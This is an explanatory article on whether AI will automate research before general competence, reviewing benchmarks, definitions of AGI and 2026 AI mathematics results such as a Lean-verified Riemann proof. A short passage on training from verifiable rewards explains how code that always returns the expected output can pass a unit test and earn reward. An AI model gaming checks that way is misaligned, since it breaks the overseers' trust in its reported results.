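# Will AI automate research before it reaches general competence? What the 2024 to 2026 capability record shows

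## The question and the record it is asked of

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the mid-2020s are general-purpose products that can each write letters, computer code and mathematical arguments. Forecasters disagree about the order in which AI will take over human intellectual work. Some expect it to automate scientific research while it is still poor at much of what ordinary jobs involve, while others expect this to happen only after it has become competent at most other things.

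Evidence from late 2026 supports both camps. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its system Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Within a day, Lean's maintainers certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog.

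Yet in two studies, research papers that AI systems wrote on their own did not meet experts' standards. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI systems the research questions from two unpublished papers, and those papers' authors rejected both results. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gathered 135 AI-written papers on research directions that working scientists had proposed, and an automated grader applying the scientists' conditions passed none of them.

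Two differences might explain the gap. A professional mathematician worked with Claude on the proof, while the systems that wrote papers worked alone. A computer can also check whether a Lean proof is valid, whereas the worth of a paper depends on the judgement of people who know the field. Old models do not explain the gap, since Lee and colleagues included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model of that autumn.

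In the science-first order, AI can do research at expert level before it matches people across the general range of cognitive work. In the generality-first order, AI matches people across that range before it automates research, or has to match them to automate it. The two could also arrive at about the same time if the same missing abilities hold back both.

### Where the two orders come from

The idea that AI would automate research before reaching general competence grew out of a dispute about what a powerful AI would look like. Earlier writers had mostly imagined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single machine with the full range of human abilities, which would improve itself and then do everything else, including science. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead described a large collection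 of AI services. He pointed out that AI research and development breaks into tasks such as chip design, benchmark development and the search for better network architectures, and that none of these "requires universal competence". Many narrower systems could therefore automate the work piece by piece, and Drexler expected high-level services of this kind to precede any AGI agent.

The core argument is that advances in AI will let people gradually automate every human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do. This argument gives no timetable. Drexler noted that the model needs no assumption about the pace or sequence in which research tasks are automated, and he expected human insight to remain necessary for some time in deciding what the automated searches should search through.

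Developers have since moved from building one system per task to training a single large model on text from every field and using it for thousands of tasks. Gains in scientific reasoning therefore tend to reach customers in the same product as gains in drafting emails, which weakens the reason for expecting research ability to arrive separately from other abilities. Part of Drexler's account still holds. One of his examples of a service was translation, a bounded job that benefits from broad knowledge of the world, and a general model used to prove theorems is a service in much the same sense.

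In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, called the automation of research a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA. He meant AI, whether one system or a collection, that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He argued that AI could have its largest consequences before AGI arrives, because "something narrower" would be enough.

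Karnofsky did not claim that PASTA must come before general competence, and he sketched ways of building it that imply different orders. Developers might train separate systems to write papers, criticise designs and judge originality, with "manager" systems to divide up the work. Or a system might first acquire generic human abilities, such as learning from textbooks, and then learn science as a student does, in which case it would be fairly general before it was a scientist. So PASTA is better read as a claim about what is sufficient for explosive progress than as a forecast of which would come first.

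Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that AI would reach general competence before it automated research, rejecting the idea that it would "first automate science, then automate everything else". Their article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, was published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their main evidence was the tasks that researchers do. An occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that only six of these, including just one of the five most important, need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Many of the others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or running instruments. They then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again found a good deal of physical work and complicated computer use. They reasoned that by the time AI can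 do all of that well, it will probably have automated a broad range of more routine jobs.

Medical science is a convenient example for Erdil and Barnett, because mathematicians handle no toxic materials and most of a machine-learning researcher's experiments run in a data centre. In those fields the argument has to rest on other abilities they named, such as carrying a complex project through over a long period and coordinating with a team. The labels are also guesses. "Plan and direct studies" was labelled as going beyond abstract reasoning, and someone else might well have labelled it the opposite way.

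Erdil and Barnett also argued that companies should earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research. They attributed only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988 to research and development, and noted that spending on labour in general is about 20 times spending on research labour. This argument is mainly about value, and it bears on which is automated first only through companies' incentives, which have turned out to be mixed. In July 2026, Wiblin observed in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that AI companies had done more to improve coding than any other single skill, partly because programmers are expensive, as Erdil and Barnett would predict, and partly because the companies badly want to automate their own research.

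Erdil and Barnett thought it unlikely that AI research would be an exception, with automated researchers building better automated researchers in an accelerating loop, because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily ideas can replace experiments. When it is below 1, more of one input makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. Erdil and Barnett cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and calculated that a similar figure in AI research would stop the loop before efficiency had improved tenfold. They conceded that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself. Even if they are right that the need for experiments would limit what automated AI research leads to, this does not show that other work would be automated first.

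Erdil and Barnett also wrote that once AI can do all of a researcher's job, automating most other jobs will be feasible too. Anyone who expects AI to automate research before it reaches general competence has to reject this claim. A forecaster who expects both at nearly the same time can accept it and add that the last abilities to appear may be ones that both laboratories and offices need, such as noticing a week into a plan that it has failed.

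The order matters in practice because it affects how much warning people get. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of automation to disrupt labour markets and change public opinion well before AI transforms science. If AI automates research first, discoveries could come at an unfamiliar rate while most people's work has changed little.

### Models, agents and training from checked answers

Most of the systems at issue are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce an email, a program or a proof. Developers first give the model its breadth by training the network on an enormous body of existing text, adjusting the numbers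 to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

In a further stage of training, reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a higher score, called the reward. Karnofsky illustrated this with AlphaZero, a program that began by playing random chess moves against itself. After each game, the training procedure strengthened or weakened connections in its network depending on which side had won. Chess suits this method because its rules determine the result of each game.

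Some tasks people want language models to do also have a settled result. Suppose the problem is to multiply 17 by 24. The model writes 16 attempts, and a small program compares the last line of each with 408. Five match and get a reward of 1; the other 11 get 0. Training then adjusts the network to make the reasoning in the five successful attempts more probable and the reasoning in the failures less probable. If *p(y)* is the probability that the model writes attempt *y*, and *r(y)* is its reward, training pushes up the average reward, which is the sum of *p(y)* × *r(y)* over all possible attempts.

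The usual check for computer code is a unit test, a short program that runs the new code on a known case. For example, a test might give a sorting function 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass this test and receive the same reward, so engineers add more cases to catch such tricks.

This method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It is appealing because a computer can mark millions of attempts without a person reading any of them. According to Wiblin, many observers, including METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, have noticed that the density of feedback in a field seems to be the best single predictor of how fast AI improves there. Coding has very dense feedback, but it has also had the most money and attention, so its speed of progress cannot by itself show how much the feedback contributed.

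No program can determine whether the work in a research paper was worth doing. Karnofsky recognized this problem in 2021 and imagined a panel of human judges rating how much an AI's work advanced science, but he called that "wildly impractical". He suggested a more practical approach of training other AI systems as judges, for example one to assess originality and another to find errors. Lee and colleagues considered AI reviewers too unreliable to grade papers on their own, so they had scientists specify the conditions that a successful paper must meet in each research direction.

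An agent is a language model that works over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a terminal, a text window for entering commands. The model writes a command, software runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The scaffold is the software that runs this loop and provides the model's tools and memory.

Scaffolds can change results a good deal, so when an agent fails, the cause may be the model or the scaffold. Lee and colleagues added a loop that restarts an agent up to five times and has it assess its work so far, because agents in early trials often stopped before they had a complete paper. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two experiments with a different model in a different scaffold to find out whether the model or the scaffold was at fault, and saw nearly all the same failures.

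A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems released months apart. SWE-bench, for example, uses real problems from software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Benchmarks become less informative as scores approach the maximum. *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, notes that about 6% of the labels in one standard set of test images are wrong or ambiguous, so beyond a certain score, errors in the test matter more than differences between systems. A more basic limit is that a benchmark can contain only tasks that somebody knows how to score.

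### The record in outline, 2024 to December 2026

- In mathematics, systems using Lean took gold and silver at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, by the chronology that Lean publishes, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026.
- In coding, Clark put the best score on SWE-bench at about 2% in late 2023 and 93.9% by May 2026.
- The length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, rose from about 40 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours in early 2026, on METR figures that Clark quotes.
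- In search against an automatic score, AlphaEvolve (2025), which pairs a language model that proposes programs with software that ranks them, yielded improvements on mathematical and computing tasks, as Kirgis and colleagues note.
- In the engineering side of AI research, the best score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results, went from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, according to Clark.
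- In the invention of new AI methods, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported in October 2026 that the best agents had reached 15% of the gain from a technique that human researchers devised.
- In open-ended research, one AI-written paper scored above the acceptance threshold of a conference workshop in 2025, and no paper met the experts' standard in the tests of August and October 2026.
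- In everyday work, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff in November 2026, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

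## Deciding what counts as automated research and as general competence

Whether the Riemann proof and the failures at everyday work mean that research is arriving first depends on how automated research and general competence are defined. AI has already reached the research milestone if solving a famous problem is enough, but not if it must also choose the problem and work without help. Definitions of general competence can vary just as much.

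Some definitions settle whether automated research or general competence comes first, whatever the evidence shows. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AGI, which matches a well-educated adult, from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Research is one of those tasks, so using Replacement AI as the standard for general competence all but rules out general competence coming first. If automated research has to include everything a scientist does, such as running a team, teaching and sitting on hiring committees, then it is all but impossible for automated research to come first, because an AI that could do all that would already be generally competent.

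### The line for research

Research varies by field and by how much the researcher has to decide.

| Field | Doing a set task | Running a project | Choosing an agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Prove a stated conjecture | Develop a theory over months, deciding which smaller results to aim for | Decide which problems deserve years of work |
| AI research | Write and run code for a method that someone else devised | Turn a question into experiments and judge the results | Decide which ideas get the laboratory's computing power |
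| Laboratory and field science | Analyse data that a team has collected | Design a study, obtain samples and cope with what goes wrong | Decide which disease or ecosystem to study |

The Riemann proof was a set task in mathematics. The rejected AI-written papers count as attempts to run a project because people had supplied the questions or directions.

Terms for automation are especially imprecise in AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They use "automation" for AI doing any part of this, from suggesting hypotheses to replacing the whole team, so a company anywhere in that range can truthfully say it is automating AI research. OpenAI's goal of a "research intern" presumably falls well short of the automated AI researcher that its chief executive,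 Sam Altman, expects by 2028. Chan and colleagues also observe that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and seldom test the choice of ideas. In one early experiment they cite, AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than experts, but this is a much narrower task than setting a research agenda.

Hendrycks and colleagues define the far end of the scale as "Recursive AI", which carries out the entire AI research cycle and produces markedly more advanced AI without human input. They say it could arrive before or after AGI.

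Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills and touch out of general competence. If research still includes manual work such as pipetting, the definitions alone make the automation of laboratory science come later. It is fairer to judge only the thinking in both cases and let technicians or robots follow the AI's instructions. Erdil and Barnett's point about toxic materials then no longer applies, but their point about carrying a long project through still does.

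### The line for general competence

Hendrycks and colleagues based their measure on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. They took ten broad abilities, adapted the tests psychologists give people, and gave each ability 10% of the total score. They scored models from 2023 and 2025.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
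|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total score does not show the zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. The mathematics tests also stop at calculus. GPT-5 already had full marks on them, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise its score. The total can therefore help identify general competence, but it cannot measure how far research ability is ahead of it.

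*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves graders to decide how to weight the abilities and whether success on a prompted question is enough. An employer would care whether a system needs prompting, because much of a job is noticing what needs doing.

The total also depends on how the scores are averaged. A plain average lets strong mathematics make up for absent memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies stricter formulas to almost the same profile, which has a plain average of 58%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 16%, and an average over a range of stricter and looser formulas is 24%. The 16% depends heavily on how the zero in the profile is handled. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with 10⁻⁶. Replacing it with 1% instead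 would give about 39%. The row with the zero is more informative than any of these totals.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how uneven a model's performance is across tasks. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. They cap the result, for example at 3 and −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped values across all tasks.

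A worked example of the jaggedness index uses two tests. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong school mathematicians, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its *z*, the number of standard deviations above the human average, is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the model was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. These two values give an index of 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, improved slightly in mathematics and greatly on the puzzles, and its index fell to 0.91.

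A system that was equally bad at everything would have a jaggedness index of zero, so a low index does not show general competence. Morris and colleagues look for general competence in a system's floor, the level below which its abilities do not fall. The cap is also a problem because it gives the same value to every performance beyond 3 standard deviations, whether by a brilliant schoolchild or a machine that settles famous conjectures. The index will therefore fall as models improve at their weakest tasks, however far ahead they are in mathematics. The two baselines also differ, since the AIME figures come from selected students. The model's lead in mathematics would be larger against ordinary adults.

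A more practical approach is to measure what share of remote work AI can do. The best-known measure of this kind is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It covers 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the score is the percentage of projects that pass. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic put the score of its Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3% in November 2026, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

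The index measures a share of freelance projects, not of jobs. A freelance project has a written brief and an end, while most jobs also involve colleagues, interruptions and work that nobody has specified. But the range of work in the index is very demanding. Specialists completed the original projects, and hardly any single adult could design a building, animate a film and mix a soundtrack to a client's satisfaction. A score of 100% would therefore mean matching a whole market of freelancers rather than one capable person.

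Partial credit also affects how automated a job appears. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on Epoch AI's own work in October, and the leading models earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, Hong found that no model met the employee standard, even among newer ones. A reader who saw only the first result might think the job was two-thirds automated.

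### One number for everything

The Epoch Capabilities Index condenses dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method to compare models that had not taken the same tests. It assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

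A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Epoch AI then fixes the units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Fable 5.2, the leader in November 2026, had about 174 points.

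Neither of those fixed points is a person, so no value on the scale means "as good as a capable adult". The benchmarks fall into five groups: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). They omit much of what Hendrycks and colleagues tested, such as hearing. Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot fully describe a model. In their data, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than the formula predicted, and worse on one involving images.

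Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software, but it scales them to the same level as the general index, which limits their use for seeing whether research skills are pulling ahead. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. If every model were far better at mathematics than at office work, compared with people, the indices would not show it.

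All these measures share a problem: an increase of a given size may not represent the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise in its index should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes this. The size of the steps depends on the assumption that the S-shaped curve in the formula has the same basic shape for every benchmark, and Lewis argues that other curves can fit the data just as well. Using a different curve would leave the ranking of models largely unchanged but could change the distances between them.

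Lewis makes the same objection to task horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If each added minute represented the same gain in ability, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

The objection is a good reason to define both milestones as thresholds, such as experts accepting a system's papers or an employer accepting its work. We can still check whether a system has passed a particular test. We can't judge the order by comparing 80% progress towards automated research with 60% progress towards general competence, because those percentages have no common unit.

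### What a failure delays

AI will automate research when it acquires the last ability that research requires, and it will reach general competence when it acquires the last ability that general competence requires. Some abilities belong to both lists. Let *s* be the date when AI acquires the last of these shared abilities, *r* the date for those that only research needs, and *g* the date for those that only other work needs. Then

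research automation = the later of *s* and *r*
general competence = the later of *s* and *g*

Automated research comes first only if *g* is the latest of the three dates, and general competence comes first only if *r* is the latest. If *s* is the latest, both arrive together.

Weakness at everyday work therefore supports the view that research will be automated first only if research doesn't need the missing skill. An agent that cannot lay out a slide may still be a good scientist, but one that forgets what it learned a few days ago will struggle in both an office and a laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues considered this forgetting a serious bottleneck in 2025, because giving a model ever longer records of its past work fails for tasks with weeks of accumulated context. Poor judgement about which questions are worth asking mainly delays the automation of research, so it supports the view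 that general competence will come first.

Machines may need different abilities from people. For example, a well-kept file of notes might replace some of a researcher's memory. Morris and colleagues expect that AI with a few very strong abilities could transform parts of society long before AGI, but that any large effect probably requires some minimum of memory or planning.

| Kind of work | Science-first | Generality-first | About the same time |
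|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable research | Expert results come early | Expert results may also come early, with people choosing the problems | Expert results may come early |
| Open-ended research | Reaches expert standard while everyday work is still unreliable | Stays below expert standard after everyday work becomes reliable | Becomes reliable together with everyday work |
| Unfamiliar settings | Weakness persists but does little harm to research | Competence comes well before automated research | One improvement lifts research and other work |
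| Everyday work | Stays patchy after AI automates a field of research | Becomes reliable first | Becomes reliable along with open-ended research |

The first row barely distinguishes the three orders, so even spectacular proofs are weak evidence on their own. Comparing open-ended research with everyday work is the most informative.

### One system, two verdicts

Whether Fable 5.2 counts as science-first depends on the definitions. It does if research means solving an open problem in physics and general competence means meeting an employer's standard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in black hole physics, and Hong found that it did not meet Epoch AI's standard.

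Now suppose research means Recursive AI, and general competence means completing a wider range of freelance projects than any one capable adult could. Nobody has published an individual person's score on the Remote Labor Index, but 41.3% across 23 fields is very probably higher than one person would score. The best agents' low score in Owen and Bye's test suggests that Recursive AI is still some way off, so under these definitions the same model is generality-first.

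Both pairs are lopsided: each sets a low bar for one milestone and a high bar for the other. A fairer pair would set a high bar for both. To automate research, AI would have to choose questions, run projects and judge the results in at least one named field, as well as the field's experts do and without their help. To reach general competence, it would have to do about as well as a capable adult at most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones, with no crippling gap such as an inability to remember. No published result shows Fable 5.2 meeting either bar.

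## Reading the mathematics record, from Olympiads to open problems

AI has probably come closer to automating research in mathematics than in any other field, and its progress has been fast. Leading models still struggled with arithmetic in 2023, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

### Olympiads and exam questions

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four and scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result. One of the four was problem six, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved, according to Glitchwire. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems, enough for an unofficial gold medal, according to Scientific American's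 *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

AlphaProof looked for proofs in Lean. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, Lean starts with two facts, *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, and the goal of finding a whole number *k* such that *a* + *b* = 2*k*. A language model proposes a step, such as choosing *k* = *m* + *n*. Lean applies the step and returns what remains to prove, 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which a standard algebra routine can finish. If the model had proposed *k* = *mn*, the remaining goal would have been false for most numbers, and no further steps could have proved it. A search program works on many partial proofs and concentrates on those that a trained network rates as most promising, as a chess program does with lines of play. Once no goals remain, the proof is valid, and no person needs to check it.

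Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof much as it had trained AlphaZero, but rewarded completed proofs instead of won games. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem, using a language model to suggest extra points and lines to draw and a separate program to work out what followed from them. People had to translate the 2024 problems into formal language before either system could start.

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind models of 2025 read the problems and reasoned about them in English, with no translation. They wrote long workings in which they could try an approach, drop it and start another. This suits research, because a model can use ideas that nobody has yet expressed in Lean. But a fluent argument can hide a mistake, so somebody has to check every line. Developers have since combined the two methods. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes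 a system from May 2026 in which language models propose strategies and Lean verifies each step. The system solved nine open problems from the long list that the mathematician Paul Erdős left.

Contest problems are a poor guide to research, because their authors make sure that a talented student can solve them within hours. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark goes well beyond them, and its Tier 4 consists of research-level questions. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

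Somebody already knows the answer to every Tier 4 question. A separate FrontierMath set contains problems that were unsolved when they were added, and Epoch AI designs them so that a program can check any proposed solution. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, containing only 1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can quickly check a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but finding a matrix that works is hard. By early August 2026, about a month before a model all but completed the exam, AI had solved only three of the 50 problems in the set, according to Understanding AI. The Decoder reported that it had solved none in the two hardest categories.

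### The open problems of 2026

| Month | Problem | Result | Who worked on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | False | An internal OpenAI model |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | False in three or more dimensions | Alpöge with Claude Fable 5 |
| September | Navier–Stokes with a smooth outside force | Speeds can become infinite | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| October | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | True | An internal OpenAI model |
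| November | Navier–Stokes with no outside force | Speeds can become infinite | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | True | Alpöge with Claude |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*, and OpenAI's model proved that it grows faster than that. Williams calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

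The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which move points in space according to formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere, and not zero, then another polynomial map can undo the first. A polynomial map with a constant, nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same place would refute it, and anyone with algebra software can check such an example. Fortune (2026) reported that Alpöge posted one on a Sunday afternoon in July and that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought it highly unlikely that brute force could have found the example, which suggests that the model did more than try formulas quickly.

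The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Some had made fluids behave oddly by adding outside forces that were not smooth, but the version of the problem that carries a million-dollar prize requires a smooth force, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find a blowup with a smooth force. Buckmaster and Alpöge later found one with no force at all, which is a stronger result because zero force counts as a smooth force.

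Credit for the September proof is in dispute. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that the company rejected all the allegations. Nobody disputes the theorem, but if Buckmaster is right, the agents had a human approach to start from and so contributed less. The proof can't settle this, because it doesn't show where its method came from.

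On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that almost all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), very roughly estimate the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. About 63% of the 372 problems have full solutions and another 27% have solutions for special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

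OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% and fully solved about 6%. This release is more useful as evidence than the ten results OpenAI published in August because it includes the failures. Willison (2026) pointed out in August that the company had not said how many problems it had paid to attempt without success. At this price, a 6% success rate on problems that specialists had failed to solve means that anyone with a long enough list and a modest budget can expect new theorems.

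### Who did what in the Riemann proof

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and returns another. The inputs at which it equals zero determine how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from a standard estimate. All the zeros that matter here have a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that it is always 1/2. In October OpenAI's model proved that it is never above 7/8 and so, by symmetry, never below 1/8. That limits the error in the estimate to roughly *x*^(7/8), which is about 10²¹ for *x* = 10²⁴. The Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly *x*^(1/2), or about 10¹² for the same *x*.

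People chose the problem, the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize for solving it, and Alpöge had wanted to solve it since student days. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt it in August. Claude failed, but it improved a related result in the process. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

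Alpöge and Claude both supplied ideas for the November proof. By Alpöge's account, Alpöge saw how two ideas worked together in a simpler setting and guided the search towards a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and Alpöge recalls being outpaced near the end (summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). So the human contribution included a strategy as well as a question. In the post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Persiflage wonders how much of Alpöge's run of results reflects skill at directing AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power, and guesses that both played a part.

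The checking was almost entirely mechanical. The Lean community blog lists four things that had to hold:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis had to be right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The 17 million lines had to compile. Dozens of people ran them and got the same exported proof.
3. The proof had to be of that statement and not of something similar. Volunteers isolated Mathlib's version in its own file, and two independent tools found that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.
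4. Every deduction had to be valid. Several programs, written in different languages, checked the exported proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The third condition matters because a computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. For example, it is easy to prove that every odd number divisible by two is the sum of two primes, because no such numbers exist.

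On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo that aimed to prove a generalised version of the hypothesis. Masullo wrote the draft, which is more than 900 pages long, without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

But Alpöge's proof came with no readable explanation. An attempt to write it out in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered unreadable, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true well before they could explain why. Alpöge expects the proof to be massively simplified.

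Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of 2026. This is a reason for some scepticism about experts' views on which parts of mathematics AI will take longest to master.

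### Counting what has fallen

Famous results are a biased sample because failed attempts are rarely publicized. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, instead uses a fixed list of open problems, ranked by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

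Counting mentions favours conjectures that other papers often assume, whether or not they are the deepest. The same bias applies to the earlier decades, though, so it can't explain the jump. Better bookkeeping can't explain it either, although it does distort some other counts. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the site that tracks Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved", but people had solved some of these years earlier and nobody had updated the list (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Solutions are much less likely to be forgotten for the hundred most-discussed problems in mathematics.

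The common objection that AI mostly finds counterexamples no longer fits the record. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) argued in August that AI's advances were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques, which was a fair description of the summer. Besides the unit distance and Jacobian results, AI disproved two conjectures in July, a 30-year-old one about networks and a 153-year-old one of James Clerk Maxwell's, both of which The Algorithmic Bridge lists.

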